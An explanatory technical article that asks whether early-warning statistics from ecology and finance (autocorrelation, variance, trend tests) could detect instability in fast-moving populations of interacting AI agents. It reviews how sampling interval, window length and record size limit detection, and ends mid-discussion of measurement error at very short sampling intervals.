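# The data needed to detect instability in fast-moving populations of AI agents

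## What warning signs are and what data they need

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that repeatedly plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools and observes the result. Many agents whose actions affect one another form an agent ecosystem. It usually has several operators, the companies or people who run the agents and hold their records. Since the early 2000s, ecologists and climate scientists have developed statistics that should change before a complex system shifts abruptly from one state to another. Very few people have tried these statistics on AI agents. Whether the statistics can work there depends first on the data: what someone measures, how often, for how long and from which position.

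*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, describes a power market in which households, aggregators of small producers and trading firms all run agents. An optimistic forecast for renewable output crosses the threshold at which several agents buy, and their orders raise the price slightly. Agents that follow momentum then buy because the price is rising. Trade news reports the rise, agents that scan the news for sentiment treat the report as a new signal, and the loop starts again. The loop ends when, for example, a power plant fails or enough agents take their profits, and the price falls sharply. The scenario is hypothetical, but the study cites earlier work documenting the capabilities the agents would need.

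Suppose each agent answers in milliseconds, or in the few seconds a language model takes to read and reply. The trading part of the loop could then repeat many times before a person finished reading the first headline. Each operator would see its own agents' orders and the public price. An observer who wanted early warning that the market was becoming fragile would need more data than this, and would need it at a speed that matched the agents.

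### Recovery and how to model it

A system is unstable when small disturbances grow instead of dying away. A critical transition is an abrupt shift to a different state after a small change in conditions. Le Penru, Bury and colleagues (2025), in *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points*, explain the mechanism with an animal population under harvest. Under light harvesting, the population grows back to its usual level after a dip. Heavier harvesting weakens this recovery. At some rate of harvest, the usual level can no longer be sustained, and the population collapses. It then recovers only if the harvest is cut by a large amount.

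Le Penru and colleagues also use the common image of a ball in a cup. As conditions worsen, the sides of the cup flatten and the ball takes longer to roll back after each knock. Similarly, a system nearing certain kinds of transition recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called critical slowing down. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) note in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* that the most direct way to detect it is to push the system slightly and time its return. Few operators would let an outsider do that to a working market, so an observer has to infer the speed of recovery from the small disturbances that occur anyway.

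The simplest model does this for one observable, meaning any quantity that someone can measure, such as a price, the number of messages per second or an error rate. Let x be the observable's distance from its usual level. Then

rate of change of x = −kx + random noise of strength s

The recovery rate is k. Without noise, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to exp(−kt), so it loses about 63% of its size in a time 1/k, called the recovery time. An indicator is a statistic, computed from measurements, that should change before a transition. The model gives two statistics that can each serve as an indicator.

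Autocorrelation is the correlation between one measurement and the next. If the sampling interval, the time between successive measurements, is d, then a share exp(−kd) of the old disturbance survives until the next measurement. Everything else in that measurement is fresh noise with no relation to the past. The autocorrelation is therefore

exp(−kd)

Variance measures how widely x fluctuates. Each random knock adds to it in proportion to the square of what remains of the knock, which shrinks as exp(−2kt). Summing over all past knocks gives

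s²/(2k)

The variance and autocorrelation both rise as k falls, because the effects of old disturbances last longer and new ones add to them. If a market recovers in one second and an observer samples it every half second, the autocorrelation is 0.61. If recovery slows to four seconds, the autocorrelation rises to 0.88 and the variance becomes four times as large. At k = 0, nothing pulls the model back, so the autocorrelation reaches one and the variance grows without limit.

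Of the two formulas, only the one for variance includes the noise strength, s. If a day of hectic news doubles s, a market's variance quadruples even though the market is as stable as before. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that variance alone can't distinguish such a rise from a real loss of resilience. When extreme shocks are common, the variance may also never settle, so that it seems to rise for no reason, as *Early warning signs of critical transitions* (2023) illustrates with heavy-tailed noise. Traffic between agents may well come in such bursts.

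Autocorrelation has a different weakness. Its value depends on the sampling interval d, so two operators who log the same market at different intervals will get different numbers. For this reason, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, prefer to convert it back into the recovery rate, k = −ln(autocorrelation)/d, which does not depend on the sampling interval.

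Real systems have more than one variable, and slowing down may not appear in all of them. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) analyses a model with a position and a velocity. Near the transition, the autocorrelation of the velocity approaches a value that depends only on friction and the sampling interval, so it shows no sign of slowing down. The position does show slowing down, but an observer who recorded only the velocity would miss it, even with plenty of data.

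### From measurements to a warning

Analysts look for a trend in an indicator, because nobody knows beforehand what single value is dangerous for a given system. They compute the indicator over a window of recent data, then slide the window forward and compute it again. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes find that fixed-length windows generally work better for detecting an imminent transition than windows that keep growing, in which old data from calm times dilute the recent change.

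The usual trend test is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of indicator values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For example, autocorrelations of 0.61, 0.66, 0.64 and 0.71 form six pairs, five rising and one falling, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 if the values rise steadily and −1 if they fall steadily.

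A healthy system can produce a high tau for several reasons. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, which makes chance trends look significant. One remedy is to generate artificial records with the same autocorrelation as the real one but no approaching transition, and see how often they reach the same tau. Slow trends and daily cycles also raise both indicators, so analysts first subtract a smoothed curve, but the amount of smoothing can itself create or erase a signal. Changing the measuring instrument, which in an agent ecosystem would include installing new logging software, can also shift variance and autocorrelation.

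Analyzing a window of data also assumes that the system is roughly the same at the end of the window as at the start. Turnover, the replacement of agents, models or connections in a population, weakens that assumption.

Tau shows that stability is declining, but not when a transition will happen. Ashwin and colleagues try to get closer to a forecast. Near the type of transition in the harvest example, the square of the recovery rate falls along a straight line, so they fit a line to recent estimates and extend it over a fixed horizon. If the line ends below a chosen threshold, the method predicts a transition within that horizon. They tested it on simulated runs, only some of which tipped. It distinguished the two groups well when conditions changed steadily and the horizon was short enough. However, extending the line is risky because a good fit to past estimates does not guarantee that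 the trend will continue.

### The time scales that have to fit

An observer can measure in clock time, at fixed intervals, or in event time, after a fixed number of events such as trades or messages. Either way, a warning is useful only if several durations are in the right order of length.

| Time scale | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval | Time between successive measurements | Shorter than the recovery time |
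| Recovery time | Time in which a small disturbance loses about 63% of its size | Much shorter than the window |
| Window | Stretch of data behind one value of the indicator | Short compared with the change in conditions |
| Pace of change | Time over which load, rules or the mix of agents shifts noticeably | Long enough for several windows |
| Lead time | Time between a usable warning and the harm | Longer than the response latency |
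| Response latency | Time needed to decide on a countermeasure and put it into effect | Shorter than the lead time |

The first requirement follows from the formula for autocorrelation. If the observer of the market above samples every ten seconds, a quadrupling of the recovery time raises the autocorrelation only from practically zero to 0.08, a change that noise easily hides. Very fast sampling does not help much either. At intervals of a hundredth of a second, the two values are 0.990 and 0.998, and successive measurements are so nearly identical that taking more of them does not make up for a short record.

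The window sets a minimum time for detecting a trend. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give 30 to 50 observations as a minimum, so at two measurements per second a window of 50 lasts 25 seconds, and four separate windows take 100 seconds. Conditions in that market would have to worsen gradually over minutes for a trend to show. If the episode from forecast to crash took ten seconds, it would be over before the first window had filled. For a related reason, *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* leaves out simulations very close to the transition, where noise tips the system before anyone could collect a window of data.

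Lead time also has to suit the response. Ashwin and colleagues point out that a warning can come too late, but also too early, when the drawbacks of acting on it outweigh the benefits. An automatic trading halt can use a warning that would come too late for companies that have to telephone each other first.

Instability is even harder to detect in advance in systems that depend on other systems. Ashwin and colleagues simulated a slow system that drives one running twenty times faster. In one version, the slow system pushed the fast one towards its threshold only while the slow system was itself tipping. Warnings for the fast system were no better than random guesses until the slow system began to tip, and after that they covered only the short time its tipping lasted. Agents that all rely on one market or cloud service could be in the same position as the fast system, with years of records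 from calm periods that contain no sign of the danger.

### Transitions without slowing down

These warning signs appear only when stability erodes gradually. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list other causes of abrupt shifts that give the indicators nothing to detect. A large shock can throw the ball out of the cup however steep the sides are. Conditions can also change too fast for the system to follow, even if it would have remained stable under a slower change of the same size. An update that alters thousands of agents within a minute might have this effect. Finally, an unlucky run of ordinary noise can push the system out of its stable state. The chance of this rises steeply as the noise grows, even though k may not change.

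Contagion is probably the most important case for agents. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes models of vegetation in which each patch of land can flip from one state to another and affects its neighbours. Past a certain level of drought, a single flipped patch can convert the whole landscape, even though every other patch is still far from the point where it would flip by itself. Measurements of the whole landscape show no slowing down beforehand. Language-model agents can spread a change in a similar way. Darius and colleagues cite an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents built on the same model played a naming game. Once the minority using a particular convention reached a critical size, the whole population adopted it. The experiment does not establish whether recovery slows before such a switch, but it does give a reason to measure the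 spread of behaviour directly.

In some systems, variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift instead of rising. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus and Watson (2019) consider a cup that becomes narrower and steeper as conditions change, so recovery gets faster and both indicators fall. An observer who tests only for a rise would conclude that the system was becoming more stable. False alarms are also possible. Boettiger and colleagues discuss a model in which both indicators rise while the system changes smoothly and never tips. Choosing an indicator therefore requires some idea of how the system is likely to fail. Ecologists have this for certain lakes after decades of study, but nobody has it yet for agent ecosystems.

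### What studies of interacting agents specify

Research on agents has so far focused on identifying risks. Darius and colleagues list 17 in seven categories, drawing on earlier literature and on two scenarios of their own, the power grid and a welfare administration. Herding and tacit price-fixing come from the power grid scenario. In the welfare scenario, one office's mistaken "high-risk" label spreads among government agents until it becomes a kind of social score. The list also includes unsafe behaviour by a group whose members are each safe. As evidence, they cite tests by Erisken and colleagues in which no linear combination of single models' results predicted the group's behaviour. This is a good reason to measure the population itself rather than rely on each operator's tests of its own agents. However, the taxonomy gives no observable, sampling interval or threshold for any of the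 17 risks, and the study leaves prevention to later work.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, considers who can intervene. It distinguishes agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Failures can arise in interactions between agents that no single organisation controls, and in open environments they appear at the scale of populations.

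Telemetry, the records a running system sends out about its own activity, normally goes to whoever runs that system. A single organisation can therefore assemble it for all its agents. In an open environment, each party, such as a model provider or network operator, can see only some of the agents' interactions.

*Human Values Matter* (2026) is a rare attempt to compute one of the indicators for language-model agents. It simulated communities of agents that shared limited resources, varied the values given to the agents, and used autocorrelation to test whether a community was moving closer to a critical transition. In larger runs with 100 initial residents, communities with benevolence as a value grew and stayed stable, while those without it declined and fluctuated more. There were only three runs for each condition. The simulation also gave the researchers the state of every agent in every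 round, which no observer of a real agent ecosystem has.

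## Simulated and laboratory collapses: how often and how long to measure

Researchers can make a simulated population collapse hundreds of times and know when and why each collapse happened, so they can count how often an indicator would have given a warning. In *No warning for slow transitions*, van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) tested how often indicators give a warning in systems of different speeds. They used four standard ecological models: a harvested resource, a lake receiving nutrients, a population dying out under growing losses, and tree cover that depends on rainfall. In each model, they gradually worsened the conditions until the system tipped. An extra parameter set how fast the system responded, from a tenth of full speed to full speed, and they ran each setting 100 times.

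Every record contained the last 2,500 measurements before the shift. Van der Bolt and colleagues computed the autocorrelation and standard deviation over a sliding window half as long as the record. They counted a detection when an indicator's trend, measured by Kendall's tau, was higher than in 97.5% of artificial records that fluctuated in the same way but had no transition ahead. In the harvest model, detection rose from about 40% of runs at a fifth of full speed to about 95% at full speed. The two indicators did almost equally well, and the other three models showed the same pattern.

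All the records had the same number of measurements, but a slow system recovers fewer times over the course of a record. Van der Bolt and colleagues use the example of human balance. The body corrects its posture in about a third of a second, so a 30-second recording covers about 90 recoveries, which is enough. The usual equipment takes 1,000 measurements a second, far more than necessary. By the same reasoning, an hour of telemetry is a long record for agents that settle within a second but a very short one for agents that negotiate over days.

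### The shortest useful window

To see how many recoveries a window needs, suppose a population of trading agents becomes more fragile, so that its recovery rate falls from 5 to 2 per second and its recovery time grows from 0.2 to 0.5 seconds. An observer compares the autocorrelation in a window before the change, a₁, with the autocorrelation in a window of equal length after it, a₂. Each equals exp(−kd), where k is the recovery rate and d is the sampling interval.

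An autocorrelation a estimated from N measurements has a variance of about (1 − a²)/N, so the difference between the two windows has a variance of (2 − a₁² − a₂²)/N. If the observer wants the difference to be three standard errors, each window needs

N = 9(2 − a₁² − a₂²)/(a₂ − a₁)²

At ten measurements a second, for example, the autocorrelations are 0.607 and 0.819. The top of the fraction is 8.66 and the bottom is 0.045, which gives 192 measurements, or 19 seconds.

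| Sampling interval | Autocorrelation before and after | Measurements per window | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.007 and 0.135 | about 1,080 | 18 minutes |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.607 and 0.819 | about 192 | 19 seconds |
| 10 milliseconds | 0.951 and 0.980 | about 1,440 | 14 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | 0.995 and 0.998 | about 14,040 | 14 seconds |

An observer who samples once a second needs 18 minutes to see a change that would show in 19 seconds at ten samples a second. Slow sampling also hid a signal in real currency data. Sampling faster than ten times a second helps little. Going from ten to 100 samples a second saves about five seconds, and going from 100 to 1,000 saves less than half a second while producing ten times as much data.

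The reason becomes clear when d is very small. Then exp(−kd) is close to 1 − kd, so 1 − a² is close to 2kd, and a₂ − a₁ is close to (k₁ − k₂)d. Putting these into the formula for N and multiplying by d gives the length of the window:

T = 18(k₁ + k₂)/(k₁ − k₂)²

The result does not depend on the sampling interval. For rates of 5 and 2 it is 18 × 7/9, or 14 seconds, which is 70 times the initial recovery time. Faster sampling cannot shorten this minimum, because the information comes from separate disturbances and extra samples only describe the same ones in more detail. *Tipping points* (Ditlevsen and Johnsen, 2010) gives the general rule that an indicator's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent measurements in the window.

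The factor of 70 applies only to this size of change. The formula gives 108 initial recovery times if the recovery rate halves and 810 if it falls by a fifth, so noticing a modest loss of resilience early requires much longer windows than noticing a large one. The length of the window also grows with the recovery time. For agents that need ten seconds to settle, detecting the change in the example would require two windows of nearly 12 minutes each.

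A change of three standard errors is still hard to detect reliably. An alarm set at exactly that level would miss half of the real changes of this size, because the estimates scatter to both sides of the true value. With 14-second windows, the observer can make about 6,000 comparisons a day, and chance alone would produce about eight false alarms. Lowering the threshold to two standard errors would detect 84% of such changes but produce about 140 false alarms a day.

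With very fast sampling, a small measurement error can also hide a rise in autocorrelation. Suppose new logging software adds random error to the second window, equal to 3% of the variance. At intervals of 10 milliseconds, this lowers the second autocorrelation from 0.980 to 0.952, almost the same as before the change. At 100 milliseconds, it lowers the second autocorrelation from 0.819 to 0.795, still far above the earlier value of 0.607. Ten measurements a second would probably be the better choice here, even though the window is five seconds longer.

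The calculation describes a single variable under good conditions. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) points out that estimating recovery in several variables at once takes much more data. Turnover, as on the agent network Moltbook, also complicates the estimate. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) explains that even without turnover, the recovery time keeps growing near a transition. The observer therefore needs ever longer windows in which nothing else changes.

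### Short records from living populations

Ecologists rarely have 70 recovery times of data. In *Effect of time series length and resolution* (2020), Arkilanian, Clements and colleagues tested how little data would be enough. They simulated harvested populations whose conditions worsened at three speeds, and sampled them at intervals from a quarter of a generation to two generations. They then shortened the records by removing the oldest measurements one at a time. The indicators needed about five generations of data when conditions worsened at a moderate speed and about ten when they worsened fast. Sampling more often made little difference.

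Sampling rate may still matter despite this result, because the indicators performed so poorly at every rate that more frequent sampling could not have helped much. Arkilanian and colleagues counted a collapse as missed if tau was zero or negative. Across all sampling rates, the indicators missed between 40% and 61% of collapses, and tossing a coin would miss half. The worked example suggests that the signal was weak because the time series were too short. With the growth rate they used, a lightly harvested population takes about two generations to recover from a small disturbance, so ten generations contain only about five recovery times. Five to ten generations is therefore better treated as the minimum for the indicators to be of any use than as enough to make them reliable.

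In the same study, Arkilanian and colleagues reanalysed a laboratory experiment with 60 populations of *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator with a generation time of about two days. They used the 45 populations whose food supply the experimenters had gradually reduced. They rarely found a warning in the number of individuals, even in the longest records, which covered 10 to 12.5 generations. When they added average body size, warnings appeared with about half as much data.

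Body size also worked as a warning sign without either indicator, probably because starving predators shrink. Shrinking is a direct effect of the food shortage and doesn't measure the speed of recovery. The analysis left out the 15 control populations with constant food, so it can't show how often body size would raise a false alarm. Operators of agents may have comparable measures, such as an agent's remaining computing budget or the length of its task queue, but these help only if someone already knows that a shortage of that kind is the danger.

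Lakes provide better evidence that a wide range of sampling intervals can work. *Time scale of resilience loss* (Batt, Eason and Garmestani, 2019) analysed algae readings taken every five minutes for 119 days in two neighbouring lakes, one of which researchers had fertilised to provoke an algal bloom. Autocorrelation rose sharply in the fertilised lake compared with the other, and the trend looked similar when Batt and colleagues repeated the analysis on coarser time scales. This fits the middle of the table above, where a tenfold difference in sampling interval changes the window by only a few seconds. The untouched lake also showed what the readings would have looked like without fertiliser, but an agent ecosystem has no equivalent for comparison.

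Even with good sampling, a record can be too short to reveal a coming collapse. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) simulated the decline of bee colonies and sampled them at intervals from a tenth of a day to 200 days. With records of 10,000 days, more than 27 years, the indicators could reach statistical significance. They also tried more realistic one-year records, and concluded that practical monitoring usually produces records that are too short and sparse.

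### When conditions change quickly

In a second test, van der Bolt and colleagues kept the harvest model at full speed and varied how quickly the harvesting increased. At the slowest rate, both indicators detected all 100 collapses. At eight times that rate, detection fell to 60% for autocorrelation and 68% for the standard deviation. One cause is that a faster collapse leaves fewer measurements when the sampling interval is fixed. But detection also declined at faster rates when they gave every rate the same number of measurements.

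Pavithran and Sujith observed a similar effect in a physical system that changes within seconds (*Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, 2021). They heated a wire mesh inside a metre-long air duct until the air, quiet at first, began loud, self-sustaining oscillations. A sensor recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second, and they computed the indicators over one-second windows. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillations started, but variance rose steeply only when they started.

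Raising the heater voltage faster shortened the warning time. This time was proportional to the rate of increase to the power of −0.76, so a tenfold faster increase leaves about a sixth of the time. On the faster runs, the alarm came at a heater power further below the tipping point, but the power reached that point much sooner after the alarm. An operator who sees a warning while load on a system is still moderate could likewise overestimate how much time is left.

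The sampling interval is also especially important for systems that tip into oscillation. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* proves for a simple two-variable system that, before such a transition, the autocorrelation approaches the cosine of the angle through which the oscillation turns between two measurements, rather than approaching one. Pavithran and Sujith's model of the duct oscillates 120 times a second, so at 10,000 measurements a second the limit is 0.997, or practically one. At 480 measurements a second, or four per cycle, the limit would be zero, and an observer waiting for the autocorrelation to rise would see no increase. Agents that alternately order too much and too little from each other could plausibly produce such cycles.

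A longer measurement window also leaves less lead time, because a warning can use only the data collected before it. *Predictability of Critical Transitions* (Zhang, Kuehn and Hallerberg, 2018) used two simple models that tip repeatedly, which produced data sets with about a million transitions. Predictions from the shortest windows were barely better than chance. They improved with longer windows and became worse with longer lead times. In one model, a smoothed standard deviation still predicted transitions fairly well 800 time steps ahead. However, the method used earlier transitions to determine which values tend to precede one, and no agent ecosystem has an archive of collapses.

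Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, compare the window needed for detection with how quickly the tipping point approaches and, because noise can tip a system early, with how long a random fluctuation would take to cause the shift. They judge that about 150 years of indirect records of this ocean current only marginally meet the conditions for detection.

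### Missed collapses and false alarms

A monitoring plan has two error rates: the share of collapses it misses and the share of stable periods in which it raises an alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, estimated both rates for three records. The records came from a simulated population that they pushed to collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove to a crash, and an Antarctic ice core covering the approach to a past glaciation. They fitted two models to each record, one of a stable system and one of a system losing stability, and generated 500 artificial records from each model.

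The study compared two ways of raising an alarm. The usual way is to look for an upward trend in variance, measured by tau. The alternative is to calculate how probable the whole record is under each of the two models, and raise an alarm if the model that loses stability fits much better. The results below use a threshold at which 5% of stable records cause a false alarm.

| Record | Measurements | Collapses caught by rising variance | Collapses caught by comparing models |
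|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Random guessing at this threshold would catch 5%. The trend in variance did no better on the ice core, although this was the longest record. Comparing models caught far more with the same data, but the test favoured it because the artificial records came from the models being compared. For the simulated population, forty measurements were too few for either method. When Boettiger and Hastings asked for 90% of collapses to be caught, the false alarm rate rose to 55% for model comparison, against 49% for variance.

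Their procedure may be more useful for agents than their numbers. Before building a monitoring system, its designers could simulate a stable market and a deteriorating one, apply the planned sampling interval and window to both, and count the errors. The count would depend on how closely the simulation resembled the real market, but if the plan fails even in simulation, the system is not worth building.

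Requiring both variance and recovery time to rise can reduce false alarms. In the simple model, variance divided by recovery time equals s²/2, where s is the strength of the noise, so the two must rise together if the noise stays the same. Ditlevsen and Johnsen therefore argue that a rise in only one is no evidence of an approaching transition. They looked for both increases in a Greenland ice record of abrupt warmings during the last ice age and found neither. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably caused the warmings, which makes them very hard to predict.

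The rule is stricter than it looks, because variance and autocorrelation can differ greatly in how clearly they show a change. The rise in variance was the clearer signal in Ditlevsen and Johnsen's own simulation, but autocorrelation was clearer in the heated duct. An operator of the duct who had waited for variance to confirm the signal would have lost most of the warning time.

### Using variance alone

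Unlike autocorrelation, variance does not depend on the sampling interval. In the worked example it grows 2.5-fold as the recovery rate falls from 5 to 2. At one measurement a second, successive measurements are almost independent, and the logarithm of a variance estimated from N of them has a variance of about 2/N. For the two windows to differ by three standard errors, N must be 36/(ln 2.5)², or about 43. If the strength of the noise has not changed, variance would therefore show the fall in recovery rate in 43 seconds, compared with 18 minutes for autocorrelation at the same sampling rate.

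That condition is the weak point, and Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, tries to get around it by examining the shape of the rise. Let u be the condition that is gradually changing, such as the load on a system. Near several common types of transition, the variance follows

V(u) = A(u* − u)^(−g) + B

where u* is the tipping point and A, B and g are constants to be fitted. The curve rises slowly at first and then ever more steeply. Masuda's method estimates the variance from 100 measurements at each value of u, and starts fitting once it has eight values. Each time a new value arrives, the method compares this curve with a straight line, using a score that penalises the extra constants. It raises an alarm when the curve wins by a wide margin three times in a row, and the fitted u* is then its forecast of the tipping point.

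In simulations of five systems that tip, including variants with unevenly spaced values of u and noise correlated in time, the method detected 93% to 100% of the approaching transitions. It raised no false alarms in 200 runs without a transition. In half of those runs, the variance grew steadily for other reasons and tau averaged 0.87, higher than in any of the systems that did tip, so an observer relying on tau would have found these runs the most alarming.

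The forecasts of where the tipping point lies were much less reliable. Depending on the system, 21% to 91% of them were off by no more than 10% of the distance from the starting conditions to the tipping point. With time-correlated noise and unevenly spaced values, the share was 32%. Early alarms also tended to place the tipping point too close.

The method needs less data than several alternatives that fit a full model of the system. Masuda cites 250 to 2,000 measurements at each value of u for those alternatives. The method is still demanding for a fast population, because the earliest possible alarm comes at the tenth value, after 1,000 measurements. At one measurement a second, that takes nearly 17 minutes, and the load has to rise throughout, slowly enough for the agents to settle at each level. Faster sampling would shorten this only until successive measurements stopped being independent.

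The false alarm tests also leave out noise that grows at an accelerating pace, as could happen among agents if message traffic keeps doubling. The method compares the curve only with a straight line, so such noise could probably trigger a false alarm. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, explaining that experimental evidence for such a steep rise in variance near tipping points is still limited.

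## Currency trading in 2008: a signal lost by sampling too slowly

Only some studies find warning signs before abrupt shifts. Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that many of the other studies missed the signs by sampling too slowly. They tested the idea on currency trading, where large moves are common and the records are dense enough that a researcher can discard most of the data and see when the signals disappear.

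The researchers took prices at fixed intervals, subtracted a smoothed curve and computed three indicators from what was left: autocorrelation, variance and the share of the fluctuations that comes from slow movements, which grows when disturbances last longer. A warning counted only if all three rose significantly over the same period and ended at values high for that currency pair. This rule guards against chance rises in a single indicator, but less than it seems to, because autocorrelation and the share of slow movements measure nearly the same property.

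Wen and colleagues first searched for the settings that best anticipated large moves. With the best settings for the Australian dollar and the yen in 2005–2010, each indicator value covered 56 minutes of prices, and each trend covered about a day. They then thinned the data in steps, from one price every 15 seconds to one every six hours.

| Currency pair | Transactions | Best interval | Signals at longer intervals |
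|---|---|---|---|
| Australian dollar–yen, 1995–2004 | 5.0 million | 30 seconds | About half became unreliable, the rest lasted to about 5 minutes |
| Australian dollar–yen, 2005–2010 | 28.5 million | 15 seconds | Most lasted to 2 minutes, most were gone beyond 10 |
| Swiss franc–yen, 2008–2009 | 4.9 million | 30 seconds | Few matched the original signals, especially beyond 2 minutes |

The largest crash, on 6 October 2008, took only 10 to 15 minutes, but signals had appeared up to three days earlier. Recording the price every 15 seconds over those three days would have produced about 17,000 measurements, compared with about 430 at ten-minute intervals. Wen and colleagues attribute the loss of the signal to having fewer measurements.

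It is harder to explain why the signal lasted as long as it did. Wen and colleagues put the market's time scale at one to five seconds. In the simple model, a disturbance with a recovery time of five seconds leaves an autocorrelation of only 0.05 after 15 seconds and almost none after two minutes. The smoothing may be part of the explanation. A price has no usual level to return to, so the indicators describe its distance from the smoothed curve, and the width of the smoothing, 25 minutes at the best setting, partly determines how long that distance lasts.

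### How far the result can be trusted

Wen and colleagues tested whether the signals were useful by comparing how often large price moves, defined as the largest 5%, occurred with and without a signal in the preceding day. Large moves were 1.7 to 12 times more likely after a signal, depending on the currency pair and the indicator. These ratios are for single indicators, without the rule that all three must rise together.

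Without a signal, a large move followed in at most 5% of cases. At the lowest ratio, a large move therefore followed a signal in at most 9% of cases, so more than 90% of those signals were false alarms. The highest ratio came from variance in the 2005–2010 data. Market turbulence tends to persist, so high variance may only have shown that the 2008 crisis was already under way. In randomly chosen periods of 250 trading days, variance beat chance 66% of the time, less often than any other indicator.

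The thinning test has weaknesses. Wen and colleagues treated the signals at 15 or 30 seconds as the truth, so a signal that appeared only at longer intervals could not count as a success. They did not try intervals shorter than 15 seconds, although the records would have allowed it. They also tuned the settings on the same data they used to judge the signals. To test for significance, they shuffled the prices, which destroys all autocorrelation. Artificial records that keep the ordinary autocorrelation produce more trends by chance, so they would have been a harder test.

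Including six-hour intervals in the comparison required windows of 600 hours, each with ten indicator values. Only the last two values contained any of the three-day signal before the October crash, and the other eight diluted it at every sampling interval. At six-hour intervals, each value was also calculated from only ten measurements, far below the usual minimum of 30 to 50.

The smoothing width increased with the sampling interval, from 30 minutes for one-minute data to more than three hours for ten-minute data and five days for six-hour data. Some signals may have vanished because of the wider smoothing. The study supports the theoretical result that slow sampling can hide a loss of stability, but the limit of two to ten minutes depends on this market and this method.

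Slow sampling can also hide what kind of event took place. *Fact or friction* (2026) compares five-minute currency data with records of every price change. A short burst of volatility can look like a single sudden jump in the five-minute data. An investigator with only those data might blame an outside shock and conclude that no warning had been possible.

### Crashes without slowing down

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2016) examined daily values of five American and European stock indices, including 115 years of the Dow Jones. Before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, the variance of the Dow rose strongly, while its autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. This pattern held across more than a million combinations of settings.

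In the simple model, stronger noise raises the variance but not the autocorrelation. Guttal and colleagues therefore suggest that growing random disturbances pushed the markets out of a state that was still stable. If so, faster sampling would not have helped, because there was no slowing down to detect.

Slow sampling probably does not explain the whole difference between the two studies. Most of the 2005–2010 currency signals survived at one-minute intervals. Guttal and colleagues also analysed one-minute data for several of the crashes and report results similar to those from daily data, though they do not show them. The two studies also looked for different things. Wen and colleagues tried to anticipate large moves within a day, whereas Guttal and colleagues looked for trends over the year before a market peaked.

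Rising variance was an imperfect warning too. The Dow had 16 periods of strongly rising variability in 115 years. Five came before the four major crashes and four before smaller crises, but seven were false alarms. One of the correct warnings began in December 1995, more than four years before the crash of 2000 and too early to act on.

Two later studies also found little slowing down. *Endogenous Crashes as Phase Transitions* (2024) reports a weak rise in volatility and no trend in autocorrelation before individual stocks fell by 20%. *The Physics of Price Discovery* (2026) used the daily orders of small investors to predict changes in market behaviour, and its predictions were barely better than chance. Its windows held only 20 measurements, so this result is weak evidence against the indicators.

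Whether slowing down appears before a crash may depend on the crash's cause. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Where does the criticality live?*, studied seven crashes in bitcoin futures, in which falling prices forced the sale of positions bought with borrowed money, and those sales pushed prices down further. With one-minute prices, autocorrelation rose before five of the crashes under most of the 39 settings tried. It rose under very few settings before the other two, which followed sudden news about tariffs. An unexpected failure at a model provider could similarly disrupt an agent ecosystem with no gradual change beforehand to measure, however fast the sampling.

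Garcia Seuma also shows why settings need testing on new events. In the October 2025 crash, the warning appeared in borrowing and order flow but not in the price. The same analysis of a crash in August 2024 gave nearly the opposite result, so a monitoring system based only on the 2025 crash would have tracked the wrong data in the 2024 one.

### Errors from sampling too fast

An observer who can store only a fixed number of measurements can also sample too fast. Utkarsh and Abrams (2025), in *Information Criteria Fail for Dynamical Systems*, simulated 2,000 noisy measurements of a disturbance that dies away. When the measurements were far apart, only the first few recorded the disturbance. When they were very close together, the record ended before the disturbance had visibly shrunk. In both cases, a standard statistical test classified the data as pure noise. A log that keeps only the latest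 few thousand entries could similarly cover too short a period when traffic is heavy.

Very short sampling intervals make some errors more important, even with unlimited storage. Traders buy a currency at a slightly higher price than they can sell it for. As buyers and sellers alternate, the recorded price jumps between these two levels even if the currency's value stays the same, an effect called bid-ask bounce.

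Let V be the true variance of the price's movement over a day, and suppose each recorded price contains an independent error with variance q. A price change is the difference between two recorded prices, so the errors add 2q to its variance. An observer who estimates the day's variance by adding up n squared price changes gets, on average,

V + 2nq

Halving the sampling interval doubles n and therefore doubles the contribution of the errors.

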